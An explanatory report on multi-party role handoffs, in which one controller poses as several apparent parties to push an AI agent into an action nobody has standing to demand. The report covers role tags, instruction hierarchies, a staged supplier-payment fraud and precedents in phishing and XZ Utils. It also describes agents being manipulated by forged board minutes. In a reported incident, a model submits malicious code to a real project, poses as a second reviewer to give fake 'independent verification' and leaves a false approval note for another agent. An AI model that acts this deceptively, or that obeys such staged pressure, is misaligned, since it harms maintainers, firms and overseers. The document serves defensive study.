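# Multi-party role handoffs: how several apparent parties manipulate an AI system

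## Background: how several speakers reach one AI system

A multi-party role handoff is a way of manipulating an AI system through several apparent speakers. One poses as a manager, another as a colleague, and another as someone the system is harming, and each makes the next one's demand harder to refuse. All of them may be one person typing under different names. The technique can work because messages from a real manager and from someone impersonating that manager can reach the system in the same place and form.

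The systems in this report run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They include familiar chat assistants and agents, which also send emails, change files or spend money.

### One stream of text

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes more tokens. Anything that is to affect its answer has to be in that sequence, including the company's instructions, the customer's question, a fetched web page and the model's own earlier replies. To keep these apart, developers divide the sequence into messages and mark each one with a role tag, made of special tokens, that shows what kind of source it came from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of message. System messages hold the general instructions and limits, and user messages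 hold what the person types. Model outputs, usually tagged "assistant", are the model's own words, and tool outputs are the results returned by a search engine, a code interpreter or another program.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a fifth tag, "developer", for the firm that builds an application on the model, and keeps "system" for messages from OpenAI itself. It defines the user role loosely, to cover what end users type and to serve as "a catch-all" for any other data given to the model. The application, not the model, sets the tag.

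A role tag records the channel through which text arrived but doesn't identify who wrote it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's application cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, and that developers may send "assistant" messages the model never wrote.

The tags also differ between companies. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, compared the main programming interfaces and found that one of OpenAI's returns a tool's result as a message with its own tool role, while Anthropic's returns it as a labelled block inside a user message. In Anthropic's format, the model can still tell a tool's result from the user's own text by the block's label, but both arrive in messages marked "user".

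### What the harness adds

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the input, keeps the memory and carries out the actions. When a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, the model writes a message addressed to a tool. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation under the tool tag and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Some actions are hard to undo, and OpenAI lists sending an email and deleting a file as examples that call for extra care.

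Memory works in a similar way. On each call, the harness supplies the earlier conversation, sometimes with notes it saved from previous sessions, and the model reads all of it afresh. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, keeping mainly the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. In a long group thread, the message that explained who holds which job could easily be cut.

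Many harnesses also let one model pass part of a job to another, called a sub-agent. The harness gives the sub-agent its task under the user tag, although, as He and colleagues point out, another model wrote the words, not a human user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats the model that assigns the work as the sub-agent's operator or user. It treats whatever the sub-agent sends back as information, not instructions, so whether a sentence counts as a request can depend on which model sent it.

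### Several people inside one user role

Most harnesses have one user tag, and that causes trouble as soon as two people talk. Take a letting agency that has put an assistant into its staff channel. On the staff's screens there are three separate posts, each with a name, a picture and a time. The model may receive something closer to this, all of it under a single user tag:

> Helen Marsh (branch manager): Please hold the deposit on flat 12 until I have seen the photos. Piotr: I went through the photos and they are fine. You can refund it. Forwarded from the tenant: I was promised this money last week.

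The names are now ordinary text. "Branch manager" might have come from the staff directory, or Helen might have typed it into a profile field, but the model gets the same two words either way. Only a few introductory words separate the tenant's complaint from the manager's instruction. If Piotr had pasted another line in the same format into his own post, the block would appear to contain a fourth speaker, unless the harness had marked where each real post begins and ends.

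A developer can write into the system message that only the branch manager may release deposits. This helps because it gives the model a rule about Helen, but the model still has only the text of the block to tell which words are hers.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three possible arrangements in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. A single-user template has system, user and assistant roles. A serialised multi-user template keeps these roles but puts everyone's words, with names attached, into the user role, as in the letting agency. A native multi-user template would give each person their own role. None of the interfaces they tested offered a native template, so they had to serialise, and they tried three ways of attaching names: a phrase saying who speaks, a colon after the name, and explicit tags around each person's words. All three, including the tags, are only text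 inside the user message.

### Training on one user at a time

The format would matter less if models had learned to tell users apart, but Yang and colleagues argue that the usual training does little to encourage this. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example conversations, each normally with one user role and a good reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and their preferences typically become a single score that the model learns to raise. Neither stage usually includes another user with different permissions, whose interests the reply must not sacrifice. A model trained this way has no explicit representation of who each user is or what each may see.

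Yang and colleagues express the difference mathematically. With one principal, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises a single utility *u*(*a*), a measure of how well the action serves that person. With *N* principals, it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), choosing only among actions that a stated policy allows. Under that policy, for instance, the agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one, or show private information to someone without permission. The weights and the policy come from outside the conversation. If nobody supplies them, the model has to infer them from the wording, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may then favour whoever writes most assertively.

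A model can still use names to follow who said what in a group chat, much as it follows the characters in a novel. How reliably it does this is a question for experiments. But following the dialogue does not give it a record of who may authorise an action such as emptying a bank account.

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "single-user assumption" for the wider habit of designing everything an assistant does around one person's preferences, memory, goals and authority. They reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people are involved. The consequences they describe include stored information leaking to someone who shares the assistant, and the assistant treating a third party's speech as its own user's input.

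### Where many parties address one system

Workplace assistants are the clearest example. In one test scenario by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of new models and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post progress updates to a personal blog. In another, the assistant controls access to a salary database that a human-resources director may consult but an engineer may not. Both people's requests reach the same assistant in one context.

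Customer support involves at least two parties even when only one person is typing. The business writes instructions in advance, and the customer, who often cannot see them, asks questions. Anthropic notes that the business is often not watching the conversation live. The records also contain text from other parties, such as a courier's delivery note, a complaint pasted from another department, or a message from someone who says they are writing on the account holder's behalf.

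A personal agent with access to email and chat can receive messages from anyone who can write to its owner. When the owner asks it to read the latest message, a stranger's words can enter its context. A stranger can also reach a voice assistant by speaking near it. Chen and colleagues use the term "non-user" for a person who never operates the assistant but becomes involved through its sensing, its stored information or its actions, such as a visitor whose remarks are picked up by a device in the room.

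When agents from different companies work together, some of the speakers are software. Anthropic gives the example of Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent that represents someone else. Claude has no duty to follow the other agent's instructions, even though that agent can be courteous, well informed and persuasive. In a larger automated pipeline, it is harder to tell which agents Claude should take instructions from, because a message from a partner company's agent may look much like one from the agent that assigned the work.

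### Basic terms

A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it is meant to follow. If a traveller uses an assistant to translate a conversation with a shopkeeper, the traveller is the principal and the shopkeeper is not. Anthropic adds that the assistant should still take the shopkeeper's interests into account and be honest and considerate to both.

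*Standing* is a party's right to instruct the system to take a particular action. A principal may have standing for some actions but not others, just as a hotel guest has the right to have the front desk open their own room but not the room next door.

A *claimed role* is a position that a speaker says they hold but that nothing outside the conversation confirms. A caller who says they are "from head office" has a claimed role. A *verified role* rests on something the speaker cannot produce just by writing a message, such as an authenticated account or a signature. An employee has a verified role if they sign in through the company's login and the software takes their job title from the personnel records. Verification shows which account sent a message, but a colleague may have sent it from an unlocked computer.

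People often confuse two common kinds of attack in this field. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model abandon the safety behaviour it learned in training. For example, a customer might present a request for a scam email as a scene in a short story. A *prompt injection* puts instructions into the model's input to subvert what the application's designer intended, as when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening software to rank it first. Wallace and colleagues call the injection direct when the application's own user supplies it and indirect when it sits in third-party material such as a web page or a search result. The CV is therefore an indirect injection if a recruiter uploads it.

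A role handoff may involve either attack, but it can also work without them. Refunding a deposit, for example, is neither dangerous nor contrary to the agency's purpose. The request is wrong only because the person making it has no authority to do so, so a filter that looks for dangerous content won't catch it.

Researchers measure attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack achieves the goal the study defined. Suppose testers plant an instruction in an email, run an assistant on it 200 times and count a success whenever the assistant forwards a private message. If it does so 14 times, the rate is 7 per cent. If the testers also counted replies in which the assistant only agreed to forward something, the rate might be much higher, so rates from studies with different goals are not directly comparable.

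### The instruction hierarchy

When text from different sources shares one stream, a model can be trained to prioritise instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024 and called it the *instruction hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and they ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party content. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones and to answer as though it had never seen those that clashed, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63 per cent and resistance to jailbreaks by over 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also made the model sometimes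 refuse harmless requests.

Laboratories have since adopted the idea in their rulebooks and in training. OpenAI's rulebook has a "chain of command", and its October 2026 revision keeps an updated version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic's constitution gives its principals different degrees of trust but says the order is not strict. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on a new set of conflicts while an automated attacker kept generating more. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

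These gains concern conflicts between tags, but Helen and Piotr share a tag. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about group chats, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members may hold different privileges inside what the model treats as one user role. OpenAI's 2025 rules use the usual tie-break, in which a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same level. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, but it makes matters worse in a shared channel, where it favours whoever posted last. Zhang and colleagues propose attaching a privilege value to each instruction, independent of its role tag. The harness would work out the value from the instruction's source, using rules the developer sets, and the people in the chat would have no say in it.

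## What a multi-party role handoff is

A building firm's accounts department uses an AI agent that can edit supplier records and prepare payments. Only the finance director may approve a change to a supplier's bank details. A message under the finance director's name tells the agent to replace a scaffolding supplier's account number before the day's payments go out. The agent asks for confirmation. A colleague in purchasing writes that they have been in touch with the supplier and the new number is right. Then someone who says they work for the supplier writes that the last payment never arrived and the crew's wages are late. Another message under the finance director's name gives the crew's late wages as the reason to hurry.

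One fraudster wrote all four messages, under three names, and owns the new account.

### Four conditions

The fraud is a multi-party role handoff because it meets four conditions:

1. At least two apparent parties address the system. An apparent party is a speaker as the system sees it, whoever is really behind the name. It can post for itself or speak through something another party supplies, such as a forwarded email or the minutes of a meeting.
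2. One controller, meaning a person or program, writes or steers these parties' messages, or several controllers coordinate them. Nothing tells the system so.
3. At least one later message relies on an earlier one and adds force to it. This step is the role handoff.
4. The messages lead to a demand that nobody behind them has standing to make.

The request is routine when it comes from the real finance director and fraudulent when it comes from someone using the director's name, because the authority to make it belongs to the person. A multi-party role handoff also requires one message to build on another. Fifty fake customers who each ask a shop's assistant for the same refund don't meet this requirement, because none of them vouches for another.

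An honest director, colleague and employee could send the same four messages, so the assistant can't recognise a role handoff from the wording alone. If its harness provides the means, it can check whether the person asking has the authority to make the request. That authority doesn't depend on how many people agree with the request.

The finance director's message supplies permission, which is the only thing the assistant strictly needs. The purchasing colleague supplies corroboration, meaning support from another source. Asking someone else is a sensible response to a doubtful request, so the fraudster has the colleague ready to answer. But corroboration is worth little when the same person controls both sources, and here the colleague's message adds only a second name. The supplier's employee adds urgency. Waiting until tomorrow does little harm until that message arrives and makes the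 assistant seem to be keeping people from their wages.

Taken separately, the colleague's and the employee's messages barely support the request. Purchasing has no authority over bank details. Late wages are a reason to pay the supplier quickly, but they don't justify using a new account, and if money did go astray, getting the account right matters even more. The fraud works only if the assistant treats each message as strengthening the same case. An attacker can also open with the employee's complaint and bring in the director later, or leave out one role, since two apparent parties are enough.

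### Cases that look similar

If a customer asks for a small discount, then a larger one, then free goods, that customer is escalating alone, and the system has only one speaker to judge.

A role handoff also differs from asking a model to play a character, such as a pirate or an assistant without rules. In a role handoff, the model keeps its own job, and the attacker changes who the other people in the conversation appear to be. An attacker could combine the two, but a defence against one may not work against the other.

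A lone impersonator sends only the finance director's message. The assistant has one claim to doubt, and anyone it asks may be independent of the fraudster. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues studied single speakers who invented authority without posing as anyone in particular. An AI buyer haggled with an AI seller over coffee beans, citing inventions such as a treaty that capped the price. The researchers generated about 30,000 such strategies from Wikipedia articles and counted how often the seller accepted less than the beans were worth to it. GPT-5 did so in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. Absurd appeals to authority succeeded more often than familiar ones, which mostly failed. Nobody else vouched for the treaty, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a second speaker.

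Real disagreements between colleagues also involve several voices and some pressure. In the scenario by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive wants a project stopped and an engineer wants it continued. Both are who they appear to be, at least one has standing, and the assistant has to decide whose instruction prevails. But disagreement doesn't prove honesty. If one controller writes both a sceptical colleague and the director who wins that colleague over, the staged argument meets all four conditions.

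### Harder cases

Suppose the fraudster telephones the firm's real purchasing officer, poses as the supplier and reads out the new account number. The officer then confirms it to the assistant in good faith. This still counts as a role handoff, because the fraudster steered the message by supplying the only fact in it. A secure login for the officer would not help, because the officer really did write the message. An AI agent in a team can pass on a deceiver's claim in the same way. If the officer had rung the supplier on a number from an old invoice, the confirmation would rest on evidence the fraudster did not supply. If the supplier itself had mistyped its account number, the wrong number would be a mistake with no controller behind it.

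Suppose instead that the unpaid scaffolder is real, and the fraudster has either found her complaint and forwarded it or told her to write to the firm's assistant. Her message is true, but it belongs to the pattern because the fraudster chose when it would arrive and which request it would accompany. If she wrote on her own initiative and the fraudster, posing only as the director, took advantage of the timing, the case is a lone impersonation. Either way, the assistant shouldn't treat her as a liar. It can pass her complaint to a person in accounts without changing the bank details.

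Several real people may also coordinate openly. For example, three buyers might write that they have talked it over and all want the supplier's details changed today. They have no authority to change them, so the assistant should decline, but because they have said they are acting together, it can count their three messages as one request. The same buyers would be carrying out a role handoff if they privately agreed to post an hour apart under their real names, each pretending to have reached the view alone.

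### Precedents with human targets

Attackers have used the method on people. In 2022, *Look What You Made Me Do*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, described its use in phishing, where an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or plant malicious software. Proofpoint attributed it to TA453, a group it believes works in support of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Until mid-2022, TA453 nearly always posed as one person, often a journalist, when writing to a target. In June it began adding other personas to the same thread, using real people's names. In one case, a supposed research director at a think tank wrote to a target about Middle Eastern politics and copied in a supposed director at a polling organisation. The second persona replied the next day, probably to make the request look genuine and draw an answer. Proofpoint calls this "Multi-Persona Impersonation"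 and says it relies on social proof, people's tendency to trust what others seem to accept.

Another campaign used four personas against two people at one university, one of them a prominent academic in nuclear arms control. One target answered the opening email and then stopped replying. A little over a week later, the persona who had started the thread sent a link to a malicious document, followed by its password. Four days after that, a different persona removed the first from the thread, apologised and sent the same link again. Proofpoint gives no figures on whether the extra personas made anyone more likely to open the document. It notes that the technique takes a lot of resources, since the attackers have to coordinate several personas for each target and may lose them all.

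The XZ Utils case unfolded over more than two years. XZ Utils is a file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system and maintained by one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In October 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him harmless improvements. From April 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*, accounts called Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens pressed Collin to accept Jia Tan's work faster.

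Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records how these messages built on each other. On 19 May 2022, Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the program. Collin apologised the same day for his slowness and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. On 7 June, Kumar replied in that thread that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and advised Ens to wait for one. Ens's fairly mild question now supported Kumar's demand. Collin later shared control with Jia Tan, and in 2024 the program's new releases contained a backdoor, concealed code that lets an outsider into a computer. The Intercept (2024) reports that another group of accounts then urged Debian, a popular version of Linux, to adopt the backdoored release.

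Kumar and Ens appeared as users let down by Collin's slowness, a mild version of the harmed-party role, and each made the other's complaint look widely shared. Nobody in these exchanges posed as Collin's superior. Kumar and Ens could ask for a new maintainer but had no right to one.

It is uncertain whether one controller ran all three accounts. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, lists Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens together as identities that pressed for the handover and notes that their email addresses followed similar naming schemes. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that the coordination was consistent with sock puppets, which are fake accounts posing as separate people. BTW Media calls this a supported inference, not a confirmed identification. If Kumar and Ens were real people who were merely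 impatient, Jia Tan benefited from their complaints without directing them, and the case falls outside the definition.

### A model that invented its own reviewer

In a July 2026 incident, the controller was an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

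In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a public software project that it apparently took to be part of its task. It opened an account on GitHub, which hosted the project, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It also wrote to both maintainers under invented identities. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas publicly warned that the change was malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

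In a post also titled *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the institute's outline of what happened next. The agent used its first account to deny the accusation. It then posed as another person on a second account, writing that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post the review a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated.

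This case meets every condition. Two apparent parties had one controller, the second supported the first, and neither had any right to put code into the project. The attempt involved fewer roles than the accounts fraud and relied almost entirely on corroboration. The maintainer refused the change. The student was suspicious of the code but had not tried to establish who the reviewer was. According to the institute, a member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment. Adding more reviewers would not have affected the test because it would not have changed what the code did.

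The agent also used the permission role on an AI system. Posing as an automated bot, it left a note for the next AI agent in which it falsely claimed that the change had been approved and was only waiting for someone to merge it.

The institute warns against reading much into the frequency. It saw few events, under unusual conditions, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate solution. It is also unclear whether the model believed its targets were real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.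 The incident still weakens one practical limit on the technique. TA453's operators had to keep several invented people consistent by hand, while Mythos 5 created and timed its own within a run of about a day and a half.

### The vending machine at The Wall Street Journal

An AI system was the main target in late 2025, when Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had it run a vending machine in a newsroom. The system, a version of Claude named Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how the staff "collectively tried to outsmart" Claudius.

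Much of this was not a role handoff. Claudius, then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict while only a few colleagues had access and became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, the investigations reporter Katherine Long, sent it more than 140 messages, persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced two hours of free goods. Long was a single speaker asking a model to play a character. The newspaper's director of data journalism then told Claudius it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. By then it had also approved the purchase of a PlayStation and was more than $1,000 in the red.

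For the second round, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it a supervisor, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Long returned with forged documents. A PDF purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's employees. Fake minutes listed people in the Slack channel as board members and recorded a vote to suspend all for-profit sales and Seymour's approval powers.

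Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fraudulent. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should accept nothing until then. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour gave in and everything was free again. The article does not report that any of the four confirmed the meeting.

The forged minutes make this a role handoff, though a borderline one. Long posted under her own name, and the second apparent party, the board, existed only in those minutes. She controlled both, the board's vote added force to her demand, and neither she nor the board could suspend sales. No one was harmed. Seymour's proposed check could also have failed. The colleagues were enjoying the game, and if one of them had said yes for fun, Seymour would have had a genuine message from an employee about a board that did not exist.

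Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) confirms the trial and presents it as red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It refers readers to the newspaper for the journalists' methods, so the account of the forged documents comes only from the newspaper. Anthropic also describes a related episode in its own office. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee offered no evidence and the voters themselves wrote nothing, but Claudius believed the claim. After a further suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a real employee, was now chief executive.

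Several explanations are possible. Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that the long conversation may have filled the model's context, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act more like an obliging friend than a business. It also found that Seymour shared many blind spots with Claudius, which ran on the same underlying model. A second agent of that kind is a poor check on the first. The trial can't separate these causes. Anthropic had asked the journalists to test the system, the models were older, and nobody made the same demand without the minutes.

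### Experiments on the parts

No published experiment seems to vary permission, corroboration and urgency together, so most of the evidence on AI systems concerns one or two of the roles.

*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes something fairly close to a multi-party role handoff. The researchers built a team with one AI supervisor and nine subagents, each responsible for an area such as messages or payments, and assembled 188 tasks for it, most of them from two existing benchmarks. A malicious subagent tried to get the supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its area. In one version it only claimed a wider role. In another it forged records of having handled such tasks before, much as Long forged her minutes. When Gemini 3.6 Flash played every agent, the claim alone succeeded in 16 per cent of the tasks and the forged records in 99 per cent. With GPT-5.6 Sol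 the figures were 83 and 85 per cent, so the forgery made little difference, and with GLM-5.3 the claim alone did better, at 80 per cent against 68. Other versions added fellow agents who were either deceived by the attacker or colluding with it. The researchers tested each strategy separately, and none included a party who claimed to be suffering harm.

For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents in a realistic rather than tightly controlled setting. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers also found vulnerabilities to identity spoofing. Case studies like this can show that a failure is possible, but not which speaker's message was decisive.

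To measure the whole pattern, researchers could give an assistant the same request in eight versions, one for each combination of the three roles being present or absent. If *p* is the probability that the assistant changes the supplier's record, they could fit

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*P* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*U* + *b*₄*PC* + *b*₅*PU* + *b*₆*CU* + *b*₇*PCU*

where *P*, *C* and *U* are 1 when the director, the colleague and the employee appear, and 0 otherwise. If *b*₄ to *b*₇ are close to zero, each role adds its own pressure, on this scale, and nothing more. If they are clearly positive, the roles strengthen one another, and tests of single roles will underestimate the danger. The researchers would also need runs in which a verified finance director makes the request, because an assistant that refuses everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

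## What gives a party the right to instruct

In the accounts fraud, the firm's rule was that only the finance director may approve a change to a supplier's bank details. Standing is a relation between a party, an action and a resource, which here are the director, the approval and the bank details. A firm could list standing as triples, such as (finance director, approve a change, supplier bank details). A party whose triple is missing from the list has no standing for that action on that resource, however senior they are.

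Authority is not the same as rank. The chief executive outranks the finance director, but the rule doesn't let the chief executive approve the change, so even a genuine message from the chief executive isn't an approval. The chief executive may have the power to rewrite the rule, but that is a separate action. A junior buyer may be free to order scaffolding without asking either of them. The supplier decides where it banks but can't edit the building firm's records. A proper change therefore needs both the correct account number from the supplier and the finance director's approval.

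An instruction hierarchy, including the many-tier version by Zhang, Li and colleagues, is also a ranking, so it helps only when two instructions conflict. In the accounts fraud, all four messages support the same change, so a ranking can't show that none of the senders had the right to ask for it.

### Four things a speaker can do

A message can give information, express an interest, vouch for someone or authorise an action. Only the last of these requires standing.

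| What the speaker does | In the accounts fraud | Who can do it | How the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | The last payment never arrived | Anyone | Check it against the payment records |
| Expresses an interest | The crew needs its wages | Anyone affected | Take it into account and tell a person in accounts |
| Vouches for a person or claim | The colleague says the new number is right | Anyone | Weigh it by how the colleague knows and who else could have written it |
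| Authorises an action | The director approves the change | Only a party with standing | Carry out the action |

In ordinary speech, information and interests can sound like approvals and orders. When a colleague says "The director is happy with it," the agent has received information about an approval, not the approval itself. If the colleague is honest, an approval probably exists, and the agent can look for it. Similarly, "We need this today" expresses an interest, though it is phrased like an order.

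A false name also undermines an authorisation more than it undermines a piece of information. If an anonymous caller points out that two invoices carry the same number, the agent can check by comparing them, so the caller's identity hardly matters. But an approval given under a false name is invalid, even if the change it approves is correct.

### The argument and its premises

The case for refusing the fraudster rests on four premises:

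1. An instruction binds an AI system only if its source has standing for that action on that resource.
2. Asserting standing doesn't create it.
3. Standing passes to another party only through a delegation that its holder made.
4. Agreement among parties without standing adds none.

If the real finance director neither sent the approval nor delegated the power to give it, no number of further messages can oblige the agent to change the record. Even if the supplier really has changed banks, the agent still has no valid instruction to act on.

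Premise 1 still holds in emergencies. If a passer-by tells the agent that a scaffold is about to collapse, the agent should respond. The passer-by has no right to direct the agent and only supplies a fact. The duty to respond comes from the firm, which presumably wants its agent to raise the alarm when people are in danger. Similarly, news of late wages might trigger a duty to report the delay, but not a duty to edit bank details.

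Some statements do change who may do what, but they are consistent with premise 2. When the director says "Piotr may approve payments this week", Piotr gains a new power because the director already held it. The same words from the fraudster would do nothing. Apparent authority, in the law of agency, is a harder case. A firm may have to honour a deal that its employee had no permission to make if the firm's own conduct led the other side to believe that the employee could make it. The employee's word alone isn't enough. If the director had approved changes by unsigned chat message for years, the firm would share the blame for the agent's mistake, but the fraudster would still have had no right to the change.

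Delegation (premise 3) has limits. A director going on leave can let a deputy approve changes until Monday, but can't give the deputy more authority than the director has. The deputy can't pass that authority on unless the director allowed it. If someone in purchasing writes "the director asked me to handle this," the message only reports a delegation and doesn't itself give purchasing any authority.

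A genuine delegation can also go wrong. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to call for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point this out and ask before changing anything. The user meant to rely on the IT department, not on whoever could edit its page, and wanted to improve security. An agent therefore has to interpret a delegation by its purpose as well as its wording. Informal delegations are harder to interpret, because deputies often stand in for their managers without anyone saying so. The premise still holds, but the agent may have to judge how likely the manager is to have agreed.

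Premise 4 needs a qualification, because agreement creates standing when a rule made beforehand gives the power to the group. Two directors may be able to sign a cheque that neither could sign alone, and a board can often do by vote what no single member can. The forged minutes at The Wall Street Journal imitated a decision made under such a rule. No rule gives a purchasing colleague and a supplier's employee joint power over the firm's records, so their agreement can at most be evidence that the account number is right.

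### Measuring who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of authority that can be measured in working software. It calls every holder of authority a principal, even an AI reviewer that nobody is working for. Each principal has an *authority signature*, which lists the operations it may perform, the binding decisions it may make, the resources these cover, and any approvals it needs or can give.

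The researchers' example is a bank that owes a client compensation. In the first version, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can compensate the client. In the second, the handler can pay directly. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it. For any outcome, the researchers look for the *minimal sufficient coalitions*, meaning groups that can bring it about but would fail if they lost any one member. For compensating the client, the first version has none, the second has {handler} and the third has {handler, reviewer}.

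The same scheme applies to the accounts agent. Suppose the payment software blocks changes to a record without the director's sign-off. The minimal coalition is then {agent, director}. The colleague can join but gains no authority by doing so, because the group would succeed anyway. The agent, the colleague and the supplier's employee together aren't sufficient. This calculation expresses premise 4. But if the rule exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the software changes any record the agent tells it to, the minimal coalition is {agent}, and a fraudster needs to persuade only the agent.

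Chen, Jing and colleagues tested 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each configuration they calculated

*v* = (outcomes it can bring about) / 599

and *m̄*, the average size of the smallest coalition over those outcomes. When Codex has to ask for approval, it can bring about 597 of the 599. The assistant needs nobody else for 318 of them and needs the user for 279, so *m̄* = (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467. In Full Access mode it can bring about all 599 alone. The change adds two outcomes to what the system can do, but it removes the user from 279 decisions.

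Labels were a poor guide to authority. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way but still lets it run commands that edit them. Plan mode and the normal Build mode could bring about the same 537 outcomes, each with a single participant.

The researchers also distinguish two effects of adding an agent: separation, where the new agent becomes a necessary partner, and replication, where it can independently do the same things as an existing agent. To tell them apart, they score each participant 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, ½ where it needs one partner and so on, then average over all 599 outcomes. The Codex assistant scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764 when it has to ask for approval. The assistants it creates to help with its work score the same, so they are replicas, which give a deceiver more agents to try without adding anyone the deceiver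 has to convince.

These measures count participants without testing whether they are independent or hard to fool. *m̄* stays at 1.467 even when Codex uses an AI reviewer in place of the user. Seymour Cash would have counted as a second participant wherever Claudius needed its approval, even though Seymour gave in. One fraudster with two employees' accounts would also count as two. The analysis does show whose agreement the software requires, which is also the first thing to establish when checking authority outside the conversation.

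### Acting without proof

Office work depends on people acting on unverified claims. They answer emails from strangers, take a colleague's word about a meeting and let in a plumber who says the landlord called. An AI agent that demanded proof every time would be safe but useless. How sure the agent needs to be depends on the stakes.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a false one, and *B* the benefit of acting on a genuine one now instead of after a check. Acting now has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

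*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If someone who says they work on site asks which public holidays the firm observes, *L* might be 1 and *B* might be 4, so the agent can answer if *p* exceeds 0.2. For the supplier's bank details, suppose the payment is £20,000 and making it a day sooner is worth £400. *L* is then 50 times *B*, so *p* must exceed 50/51, or about 0.98.

Even if 19 out of 20 such requests are honest, the agent should check first, because acting at once gains an average of 0.95 × £400 = £380 and loses an average of 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,000.

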